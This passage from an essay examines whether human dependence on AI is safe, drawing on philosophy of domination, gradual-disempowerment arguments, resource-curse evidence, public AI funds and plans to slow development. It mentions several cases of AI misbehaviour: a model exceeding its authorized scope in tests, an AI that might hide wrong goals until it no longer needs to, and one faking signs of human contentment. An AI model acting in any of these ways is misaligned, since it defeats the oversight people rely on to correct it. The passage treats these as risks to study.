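In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that Sparrow's argument would also count against God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's life, and no one could remove him from power, yet many people who value freedom want God to exist. They must either change their minds about God or reject one of the argument's premises. Luck questions whether domination by a friendly AI would be so bad.

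Believers can agree that God dominates them and still think that his goodness more than makes up for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats freedom from domination as one good among others. Luck's comparison is less useful for deciding whether to build such an AI, because the God he describes is perfectly good by definition, whereas people would have to test whether an AI was friendly, and they could be wrong.

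For now, the party that dominates AI users may be a company or government rather than the AI. Pettit says that a dominating party must be an agent, individual or collective, that knows it has the power to interfere. Companies and governments clearly meet that description, but whether any current AI does is disputed. When the US government had Claude Fable 5 taken down, the model's users were at the mercy of officials and Anthropic. On Pettit's account, some kinds of dependence on AI would therefore be objectionable even if the AI had no will of its own. A law that limited when a company or government could withdraw an essential model would make the model's users freer, even if they needed it just as much.

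The account is harder to apply to an AI bound by rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two views of when power is arbitrary, the kind that makes people unfree. On one view, power is not arbitrary if effective, publicly known rules reliably constrain it. On the other, the people affected must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Suppose an AI ran the economy under published rules that it could not break and people could not change. People might count as free on the first view, but they would not on the second. The control defined at the start of this section also requires that people be able to correct the AI if the rules turn out badly.

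### Kittay and MacIntyre on dependence

*Love's Labor* (1999), by the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, treats dependence as a normal part of life. Kittay drew partly on her experience of raising her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and will always need care. Kittay objects to theories of justice that picture society as an agreement among independent equals, because these theories leave out people like Sesha and their carers, who often can't earn a living while providing care. She argues that carers have obligations to the people in their charge, and that society in turn must support the carers.

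Alasdair MacIntyre argues more broadly in *Dependent Rational Animals* that people learn to think for themselves only because others have looked after them and taught them. Everyone begins life helpless, and most people are ill or disabled for part of it. He thinks people in a good community care for those who need it without expecting an equal return from the same people. Someone who can't speak for herself may need a friend who knows her well enough to do it for her.

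Much of this is compatible with Pettit, who never says people should be self-sufficient. He and Kittay disagree about the power a carer can't avoid having. Kittay accepts that a carer has far more power than the person she cares for, but thinks it becomes domination only when the carer misuses it. Pettit thinks unchecked power is domination even when the person who holds it is kind.

Parents are the usual test case for Pettit's view. Critics point out that small children are subject to their parents' will, and that nobody thinks family life would be better without that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a relationship can be valuable as a whole even if some parts of it are not. Children's rights improved family life by limiting what parents could do, even though some unchecked power remains. That answer is convincing, and it brings the two sides closer in practice. Kittay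 wants obligations and public support for care, while Pettit wants checks on power, and a social worker who visits a struggling family may provide both support and a check.

Neither book is about AI, but extending their arguments to it gives a good reason not to treat every kind of dependence on AI as degrading. A man with dementia might rely on an AI to manage his medicines and money, and be unable to judge how well it did. He would have lost control, but he could be quite safe if his daughter checked the accounts and a court could order a change. On Kittay's view, that could be a decent arrangement. Pettit could accept it too, because the daughter and the court would limit what the AI or its maker could do to him.

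The argument is much harder to extend to everyone at once. The man with dementia is safe because other people can still judge and replace his AI. If nobody could, the AI or its owners would have to meet their obligations without anyone outside to enforce them. MacIntyre's communities also rely on people who receive care at one time giving it at another. An AI has no childhood or old age in which it would need people's care, so it would have to keep caring for them without that bond. It might do so if its developers had trained it well, but people would be relying on its good behavior as a slave relies on a kindly master.

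## The argument that human prosperity would not outlast human usefulness

Employers pay wages because they need work done, and governments look after their citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, so most people don't have to rely on kindness. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could end this need without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in AI ability. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work and consent. AI is a cheaper substitute for people in all three, and competition rewards whoever hands over the most to AI. People who lose influence in one domain then find it harder to defend themselves in the others. The researchers think this could plausibly lead to human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

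If they are right, people could receive the medicines and incomes that Amodei forecasts and later lose them, even though nothing went wrong with the machines. The withdrawal test can't detect this danger, because the AI keeps running while less and less of what it produces goes to people.

### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas bring it to a customer they don't know, mostly because she can pay. She can pay mainly because someone else needs her work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If machines did all the work and nothing else changed, ordinary people would lose most of the money they now use to decide what the economy makes.

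Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police who will obey orders. Those soldiers and police have families among the people they might have to suppress. Kulveit and colleagues think these needs helped bring about mass schooling and the vote. The authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan, for example, invested in education and the rule of law, and both countries became democracies after about two generations.

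The argument about culture is that harmful ideas have needed human followers, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could spread a doctrine among themselves and act on it, it could do more damage because it would not need people to survive. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so the example falls far short of a culture that can survive without people.

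Usefulness can't be the only reason institutions treat people well. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither country took the vote away from the young men its army no longer needed. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom do no paid work. But governments in those countries still depend on the taxes of working people, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. No government has yet been able to do without the work of nearly all its people. These cases show that people can keep rights after one reason for granting them has gone, but not that they could keep them after every practical reason has gone.

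Economists have good reason to doubt that AI will make people useless. Labor's share of American income stayed near 60 percent through the arrival of tractors, electric motors and computers, as people who lost one kind of work found another. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic but a person has to know which sum to do, whereas AI can increasingly do both.

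People might still prefer a human for some jobs, and most parents would probably want a human teacher for their children. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays that compares AI with oil, replies that a state that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to fund schools, even if parents still want human teachers. This reply works only if parents have also lost the money to pay a teacher themselves and the votes to make the state pay. That may happen, but the reply can't assume it, because the argument is supposed to prove it.

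### Competition and early action

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate much further than their managers would choose. AI systems can work day and night, and a company can copy a good one for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for AI. Automation can also speed up because people expect it. If students think AI will soon read X-rays, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will then need the AI more.

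Governments face similar pressure from rival governments, and the argument is stronger in their case because a country with a weak army can lose its independence. Drago and Laine give the ancient example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies, and power spread more widely. Armies of autonomous weapons could reverse that change by making military strength depend on machines and whoever commanded them.

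In democracies, voters could act before they lost their influence. For some years, many of them will still have jobs and be able to strike as well as vote. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. If tens of millions of workers saw the same threat coming, they could demand limits on AI, or a share of its profits, while employers and governments still needed them.

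Kulveit and colleagues doubt that limits on AI would be enough, and see them mostly as a way to buy time. Companies that profit from AI would spend some of the profit to influence laws and public opinion. The limits would also cost money, and the more they cost, the harder companies would try to get around them. If one country limited AI alone, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had given up the most.

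That last point is weaker for income than for defense. American income per head overtook Britain's more than a century ago, and the British did not lose their votes as a result. Governments have also sometimes acted before most people had suffered any harm, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But those chemicals had affordable substitutes, while limits on AI might mean giving up years of rapid growth. Voters would also have to demand those limits while their incomes were rising and there was no obvious emergency.

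### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in either relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people would still be well off but would have lost influence. They might live on investments or government payments while nearly all new production went into things like data centers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have little influence over the countries they are part of, even though their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever.

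Absolute disempowerment, in which people can't secure even their basic needs, could happen in an economy that looks rich. AI systems, or the companies running them, might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and producers might then stop supplying food or housing to customers with little money. Things that need little land or energy, such as entertainment and mood-lifting drugs, could stay plentiful.

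A simple example shows how people could grow richer on paper and still be unable to afford what they used to buy. Suppose output grows 100-fold while the share that goes to people falls from 100 percent to 5 percent. With a constant population, their income rises fivefold, since $100 \times 0.05 = 5$. Suppose also that necessities used to take up 30 percent of their budget and become 20 times as expensive, while other prices stay the same. If their old budget was 1, the same goods now cost

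$0.3 \times 20 + 0.7 \times 1 = 6.7$

With an income of 5, people can buy only about three-quarters of what they bought before. Even if all other goods were free, they would have to eat less or live in smaller homes, because the old quantity of necessities alone would cost 6.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If necessities became 14 times as expensive instead of 20, people could just about afford their old purchases. They would come out slightly ahead even with a 20-fold rise if they kept 7 percent of output instead of 5. A 20-fold rise is also far from inevitable. It could happen if spending on necessities grew 100-fold along with the economy while their supply grew only fivefold. But AI could increase food production and make energy cheaper, and governments could reserve farmland for farming, as many already do.

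People have starved before because others could outbid them for food. In Bengal in 1943, wartime spending drove up the price of rice much faster than the wages of farm laborers, and two to three million people died. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the harvest had not been unusually bad, and that many victims died because they could no longer afford the available rice. Some historians think the shortage was worse than he claimed. Either way, the price of rice mattered more to a laborer's family than the total output of British India.

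The example leaves open who receives the other 95 percent. Profits today belong to shareholders, who are mostly people, directly or through pension funds. If a thousand billionaires owned all the machines, the human share of income would still be close to 100 percent, and everyone else could be in the position of the Bengali laborers. The human share could fall to 5 percent only if AI systems owned property or companies kept reinvesting their profits and never paid them out. Kulveit and colleagues think that either a few people or AI systems could end up with most of the power.

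The best reply to the price example is that people may own the capital. Someone who owned farmland or part of a power company would gain from the same price rises that ruined a tenant. If land and energy became the scarcest things in the economy, their owners would become very rich, and those owners are currently people and governments.

Kulveit and colleagues respond by citing the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a good precedent for relative disempowerment but a poor one for absolute disempowerment, since the aristocrats lost control of Parliament but very few went hungry.

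Ownership has two more serious weaknesses. Most people own very little. The poorer half of American households holds only about 1 percent of the country's shares. Property is also worth something only if a government protects it. In 1917, Russia's landowners lost their estates within months. Korinek and Stiglitz consider a future in which people are too weak to defend their property rights. People with savings would therefore need the state to protect their property, and everyone else would need it to pay them an income, when the state had much less need of either group.

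### The comparison with oil

Some governments already depend largely on revenue that their citizens did little to earn, such as oil money. Countries like these tend to do badly, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government funded by oil can collect its revenue with a small workforce and gains little from educating everyone else. Drago and Laine argue that AI could produce an "intelligence curse" for the same reason. They expect AI to be worse than oil because it could also replace the officials and soldiers that an oil state still needs, and because it doesn't run out.

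They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if company taxes rose to similar shares of revenue elsewhere. But Norway is one of the best-governed countries, so a 30 percent share may not be much of a warning.

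Norway has a large oil income, and its citizens have long lives, high incomes, and full control of their government. Drago and Laine attribute this to excellent institutions. They quote the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, with an honest civil service and a critical press. The government also still needs its citizens, because about 70 percent of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, chiefly taxes on people who work. Norway is therefore evidence that a democracy can manage a large unearned income, but not that it could manage if nearly all its income were unearned.

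For decades oil paid for most of Alaska's general state spending, and the state abolished its income tax in 1980. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the dividend to help close a budget gap. Two years later Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore it in full, though the legislature then refused to pay as much as he wanted. Alaskans could therefore still punish a politician who cut their payments, even though the state hardly taxed their work. But they also had federal courts to protect their vote, and a country ruled by an AI-funded government might have no higher authority to do the same.

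The Gulf monarchies are a closer match. Citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates pay no income tax, have free schooling and health care, and can often get a government job. Life expectancy in these countries is about 80. Citizens have little political power, and rulers can quickly take it away. Kuwait had the strongest parliament in the region until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The state still provided free health care afterward. This arrangement is close to relative disempowerment and has lasted about half a century.

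The Gulf states are also evidence against a simple link between usefulness and prosperity. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who do most of the work but receive far less than the citizens. The citizens could stop working without much harming the oil industry. They prosper because they belong to the group the rulers favor. If AI replaced the foreign workers, the citizens might not notice much difference, as long as the rulers controlled the AI as firmly as they now control the workers' visas.

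But rulers don't always favor their citizens. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had been very poor when their long-serving autocrats took power in the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. This is a better comparison than the usual one between Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which differ in many more ways.

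Eibl and Hertog think that fear explains much of the difference, and that rulers with oil share their money with people who might otherwise overthrow them. Oman's sultan, Qaboos, came to power during a Marxist rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar, and he built roads, clinics and schools partly to win people over. Saudi Arabia's king also responded to revolutions in nearby countries in 2011 by promising about $130 billion in new spending.

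Drago and Laine don't think people should rely on this in a world with powerful AI. Rulers would still have no economic reason to invest in their people, and they could return to repression once the threat had passed. AI could also find plotters early and replace soldiers who might change sides with cheap drones. This last objection is the most serious, because these tools would remove the rulers' reason to share. Bahrain is a partial precedent. It recruits many of its police and soldiers from abroad, and in 2011 it crushed mass protests with the help of Saudi troops. Yet Bahrain's citizens kept their free health care, so a government that can defeat its people doesn't necessarily stop providing for them.

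AI doesn't run out, which could help people as well as harm them. Nauru's prosperity ended when its phosphate ran out. Governments with an inexhaustible source of income would not face that problem, and could afford to be generous for as long as they wanted. Drago and Laine emphasize the harm, arguing that oil states have a reason to educate their people because the oil will run out one day, and that an AI state would lack that reason.

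### Does oil make governments less democratic?

People are more likely to keep their share if they can vote out a government that takes it away, so it matters whether unearned income weakens democracy. Political scientists have studied this question in far more countries than these few.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) scored governments in 113 countries from 0 to 10 for democracy between 1971 and 1997, and compared the scores with fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic the country had been before. Each additional percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 45 percent of GDP, would score about 1.5 points lower than a similar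 country with no fuel exports.

Oil seemed to harm democracy most in poor countries. In Ross's model, a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 per person would lose 0.93 points if it discovered a field that produced $10 billion of oil a year for export. With an income of $8,000 per person, it would lose only 0.16. Ross notes that large discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. He found at least limited support for three explanations: governments with oil can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on security forces, and countries can grow rich without the education and skilled jobs that usually help produce democracy.

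These results come from comparing different countries as well as the same country at different times. Saudi Arabia has more oil and less democracy than Portugal, but it was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. A stricter method, fixed effects, compares each country only with its own past. Ross reports in a footnote that when he used this method, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. Lasting differences between countries, such as their history, could therefore explain much of the pattern, although 27 years may simply be too short to detect oil's effect within single countries.

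Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) pursued this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data going back to 1800 to observe many countries before and after they began to rely on oil or minerals. They found no sign that growing reliance on natural resources made countries more authoritarian, and in many of their tests it seemed to make them slightly more democratic. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbors, and that the region's dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

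Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry, and Andersen and Ross found that from about 1980 onward, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. This is a plausible answer, because oil can strengthen a ruler only if he gets the money. Someone convinced by Haber and Menaldo might still object that it leaves only a few decades of data to support the theory.

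Hundreds of studies have examined the question since 2001 (Ross 2015, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*). According to Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, another of Ross's reviews concludes that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable, which is a narrower claim than that oil destroys democracies. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. One reason may be that weak institutions keep themselves weak. In a model described by Princeton University, corrupt governments can waste the money that would have built up other industries, which makes the country rely even more on its resources.

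This evidence is mildly reassuring about how established democracies would fare with AI, but worrying about dictatorships, which AI could make much harder to remove. It can't settle the question for democracies, because an oil state still needs people to collect its taxes, command its army and enforce its laws, and any of them might refuse an order. If AI did those jobs too, a democracy could lose that protection, which oil wealth has never threatened.

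### AI that represents its users

AI might also strengthen people's influence if it served their interests faithfully. Few people can now afford a lawyer to read every contract or a lobbyist to follow every bill, but an AI could do both for almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that would represent people in this way and keep up with other AI systems.

They don't think loyal AI would be enough, however, because society could keep drifting even if every system did what its user wanted. Suppose a tenant and her landlord each have a perfectly loyal AI. The landlord's AI finds a company that will pay four times the rent to put a data center on the site. The tenant's AI can check her lease, negotiate for more time and find her a cheaper town, but it can't give her the money to match the offer. She loses her home even though both AIs served their users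 well.

Loyal AI delegates would probably help people more in politics than in the housing market. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will find it hard to coordinate against a gradual loss. Delegates could tell a million tenants how a planning law would affect them, work out a demand that most supported, and organize a campaign within days. That would make early action by voters much more likely, but it would still depend on a government that had to listen and on nobody else being able to change the delegates' loyalties. A company running the delegates on its own servers, for example, could change those loyalties with an update.

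### Jedlička's critique

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence to spread from one domain to another, and some attempts to prevent this might make it worse. If machines took over most work, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would have money, but the government that used to depend on their taxes would have economic leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues say that this merely shifts the burden from the economy to the state. For similar reasons, The Intelligence Curse argues that better institutions alone would not be stable, and that people also need to remain economically useful. Public wealth funds raise the same worry, because a government that nobody could remove could empty them.

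Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar theory by Atoosa Kasirzadeh say too little about how people would react. He accepts that societies consist of connected systems, but complains that in both accounts each loss only makes the next one worse. Losses also provoke resistance. The textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize.

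Jedlička thinks expectations alone could change the outcome. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. A prediction that AI will leave people powerless could instead alarm them into preventing that outcome. He calls a reaction strong enough to redirect the development of AI a "social singularity," and says it could happen before the technology arrives.

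Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is global and permanent. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government controls both companies and public debate more tightly. Some countries might keep people in charge and give others an example to follow. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition is a partial answer, because those countries could fall behind. But the case of Britain suggests that a country can fall behind in wealth without losing its independence.

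Jedlička is right that a smooth and unopposed decline is unlikely, but resistance can fail. The British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites and hanged some of their leaders, and the machines spread. The Swing rioters did better for a time, as many farmers put their threshing machines away for years. In both cases the government needed human soldiers to restore order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI-powered surveillance and policing could prevent revolt, though Jedlička says they barely develop the point. Much depends on whether governments could automate their police before large numbers of people lost their jobs, and neither paper estimates which would come first.

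Jedlička concedes that disempowerment could still happen. Society might follow the gradual path for years before a sudden revolt, and a government that suppressed the revolt could end up stronger. His critique therefore makes disempowerment less certain but does not show that people would be safe.

Kulveit and colleagues say little about how likely the process they describe is or how fast it would happen, and they offer no probability of their own. They quote AI researcher Andrew Critch's personal estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, mostly between 2030 and 2040. They do propose ways to track the process, such as measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI makes. If labor's share of income fell far below 60 percent and democracies kept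 spending as much on schools and health, the claim that institutions serve people because they need them would look much weaker. If that spending fell along with wages, even in countries like Norway, people would have good reason to believe the claim, though by then they might have less power to act on it.

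## Arrangements meant to let dependent people keep their gains

If people might lose the power to protect their share of AI's gains, they need to secure that share while they still can. They could keep the ability to stop AI and manage without it, own the machines, build AI whose goal is to look after them, or hand over work and decisions more slowly. Each idea has serious supporters, but none would make people independent of AI.

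### Keeping the power to stop AI

People who want to stay in charge of AI need a way to halt it, staff who can judge its work and take some of it back, and a fallback they have tested. Without all three, they can't reverse delegation in practice.

The US government already has some of the legal power to block AI models, since it had Claude Fable 5 taken down on 90 minutes' notice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would formalize such a power and require a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI. But he thinks officials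 can't avoid contested judgment calls, because the science of measuring these risks is too immature.

Failures of older technology provide some evidence on how well fallbacks work. In May 2021, Ireland's public health service shut down all its computer systems after criminals attacked them. Hospitals went back to paper and canceled many appointments. The criminals handed over a decryption key within a week, but the service took about four months to restore everything. Emergency care continued on paper because the hospitals still had all their doctors and nurses, many of whom remembered working that way.

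Airlines try to maintain pilots' skills by testing them regularly in simulators. This generally works well, but only for the emergencies that pilots practice. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The two copilots at the controls were qualified, but they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The plane stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. American regulators later urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights.

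Organizations have a reason to skimp on fallbacks when other people bear part of the harm from a failure. Suppose a hospital group can keep enough spare staff to work without AI for $2 million a year. Each year there is a 1-in-20 chance of a long failure, which would do $60 million of harm without the spare staff and $10 million with them. The fallback prevents an average of $2.5 million of harm a year, which is more than it costs. But if patients bear half of that harm, the group saves an average of only $1.25 million a year and will probably let the staff go. Regulators would have to require the fallback and test it without much warning, as with fire drills.

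Even a good fallback preserves much less than AI provides. If AI had raised incomes fivefold and the fallback could restore only today's standard of living, switching off the AI would cost people 80 percent of their income. They would survive, which is the main purpose of a fallback, but they would tolerate a great deal before switching the AI off.

Keeping people in some jobs, even if AI does them better, could also help prevent illegal acts. *Liberty by Design* argues that institutions often avoid such acts because employees might refuse or tell the public, and that most soldiers would never fire on civilians. But soldiers' refusals have not always prevented violence. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other units opened fire. Two years later an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament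 during a coup, and the coup collapsed. Refusal fails as a check when a ruler can find others who will obey, but with fully automated forces there would be no soldiers to refuse.

### Owning the machines

A Forecasting Research Institute survey asked economists to imagine extremely rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, they expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, the highest share since 1939, and they expected roughly 10 million fewer jobs (Marginal Revolution, *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, 2026). The economists favored retraining, but they expected it to bring only about 1 percent of adults back into the labor force (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). Shared ownership would give people an income whether or not they found work.

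The proposals differ in how much they would collect and when. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, from autumn 2025, proposes a tax on corporate equity that would start only after job losses. The plan also tracks underemployment and wages that lag behind prices. In April 2026, OpenAI published a plan for a national fund, paid for partly by AI companies, that would give every American a stake in the growth. It would also shift taxes from payrolls to capital gains (Small 2026, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*). The New Republic reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed moving 50 percent of the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund that would pay every American a dividend.

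How much would such a fund pay? If AI companies earn a total profit of $P$ a year, the fund owns a share $s$ of them, and $N$ people divide its income equally, each person receives

$d = sP/N$

The table gives the result for 340 million Americans, assuming that the companies pay out all their profits.

| Yearly profit of AI companies | Paid to each person if the fund owns 5% | Paid to each person if the fund owns 50% |
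|---|---|---|
| $400 billion (4% on companies worth $10 trillion) | $59 | $588 |
| $7 trillion (a tenth of US output in 2050, after growth of 3.5% a year) | $1,029 | $10,294 |
| $180 trillion (60% of an economy ten times today's) | $26,471 | $264,706 |

If AI companies stayed at the smallest of these sizes, even Sanders's fund would pay less than $50 a month. The surveyed economists expected rapid AI progress to bring growth of 3.5 percent a year. A half share of a tenth of that economy would help a family a good deal but would not replace a salary. But if output grew tenfold, a 5 percent stake would pay more than a half share would at the growth rate the economists expected.

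People who disagree about AI could therefore agree on a small stake now, because those who expect explosive growth can afford to give up 5 percent of it and those who doubt it would expect to lose little. However, the dollar figures don't account for prices. As in the earlier example, an income several times larger might buy less food and housing if AI companies were competing for the same land and energy.

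The owners would still depend on AI to produce the income and on a government to protect their claim. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a public fund well, but governments can also be tempted to cut the payments, as in Alaska. Companies might also keep their profits instead of paying them out, or the growth might go to newer firms that the fund did not own.

Giving each person shares directly would make it harder for one official to cancel a payment, but it would create other risks. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were poor and had little idea what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply or put them into funds that failed. A few businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. A law against selling the shares would prevent this, but it would not stop a government from taking them, as Argentina's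 did with its citizens' private pension accounts in 2008.

The New Republic's article argues for ownership because a check can replace a wage but not the identity that came with the work, though owning one 340-millionth of a fund seems unlikely to give anyone an identity either. A better reason is that shares usually carry votes. A fund that held half the stock could appoint directors and demand safer practices, while someone who only receives a check has no say in the company. But if the government cast those votes, it would control both the AI and everyone's income.

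In the largest American trial of a universal income, 1,000 people with low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. Because outside donors had promised the money for a fixed time, and everyone around the recipients still had to earn a living, the trial could not test whether a government would keep paying people it did not need.

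### AI that wants to look after people

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, doubts that people can keep control of AI much more intelligent than they are. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He wanted developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct, though he did not know how. He thought an AI with such an instinct would not want to remove it, because it would not want people to die.

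Hinton's comparison of people to babies is about protection rather than control. People protected in this way would depend on AI for everything and remain in the position of babies. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with him for a related reason. She wanted AI to preserve people's dignity and their ability to act for themselves.

The comparison shows that a strong creature can care for a weak one without expecting anything in return. But mothers acquired that tendency over millions of years in which neglected infants died and left no descendants. AI developers have much less time and can't accept mistakes on that scale as a way to learn. Misleading signals can also trigger instincts. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, partly because the chick's rapid calls sound like a whole brood. An AI trained to respond to signs of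 human contentment might similarly learn to produce those signs whether or not people are content.

Human parents can also give up their children under pressure. In some nineteenth-century European cities, parents left a quarter or more of all newborns at foundling homes, often because they could not afford another child. Looking after people might cost a hugely productive AI economy very little, which would put it under less pressure than those parents.

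In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei considers an economy in which AI systems trade with one another and give people large amounts of resources, based on what the systems think makes sense to reward in them. The systems' judgment would ultimately derive from human values. He mentions this as one of several possibilities and says they could all have many problems.

The standards would matter a great deal to people who had no other income. AI systems might reward someone for caring for a sick parent or learning the violin, and have to decide whether a bad violinist should receive less than a good one. People disagree about what deserves a reward, so the designers would have to choose whose values to use. Values also change, so people would need some way to revise the standards. Otherwise they would be rewarded according to the values of earlier generations. An AI that had set rewards in 1900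 by the standards of the time, for example, would probably have paid women to stay at home.

Competition could also weaken the arrangement. Suppose half of the AI economy belongs to companies that give people 10 percent of their profits, and the rest give nothing. If a company that reinvests everything grows by 50 percent a year, one that reinvests 90 percent grows by 45 percent. After 20 years the giving companies' share would fall from a half to about a third, and after 50 years to less than a sixth. People would still receive 45 percent more each year, so at first they would lose influence rather than income. They could lose both if the other companies outbid them for land and energy. A tax on every company would prevent this, but would require an authority that the AI systems had to obey.

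Developers can't yet ensure that AI keeps to the limits of a task, which is much easier to specify, and easier to test, than caring for people for centuries. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests. A model may exceed its limits by pursuing a task too hard, so the result is not evidence that it would harm people if it had the chance. But it does count against any plan that needs dependable AI soon. OpenAI could also withhold this model because customers did not yet depend on it.

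Testing might not reveal the worst failures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a very capable AI with the wrong goals might realize its goals were wrong and hide them until it no longer had to. If he is right, decades of kind treatment would be weaker evidence of an AI's character than of a person's, because a person has fewer chances to gain by waiting.

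### Slowing the handover

The most detailed proposal for slowing down is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo and five colleagues published in July 2026. It describes the plan they recommend, Plan A, year by year. They put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, but they intend the consequences they describe as predictions of what would happen if governments tried it.

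In one scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, when AI is about a year from taking over all AI research. Each country moves its AI chips into data centers the other can inspect. Companies must publish their research, so dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s, everyone stops at AI about as capable as the best human experts and uses it to study how to make more powerful AI safe. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives in 2040.

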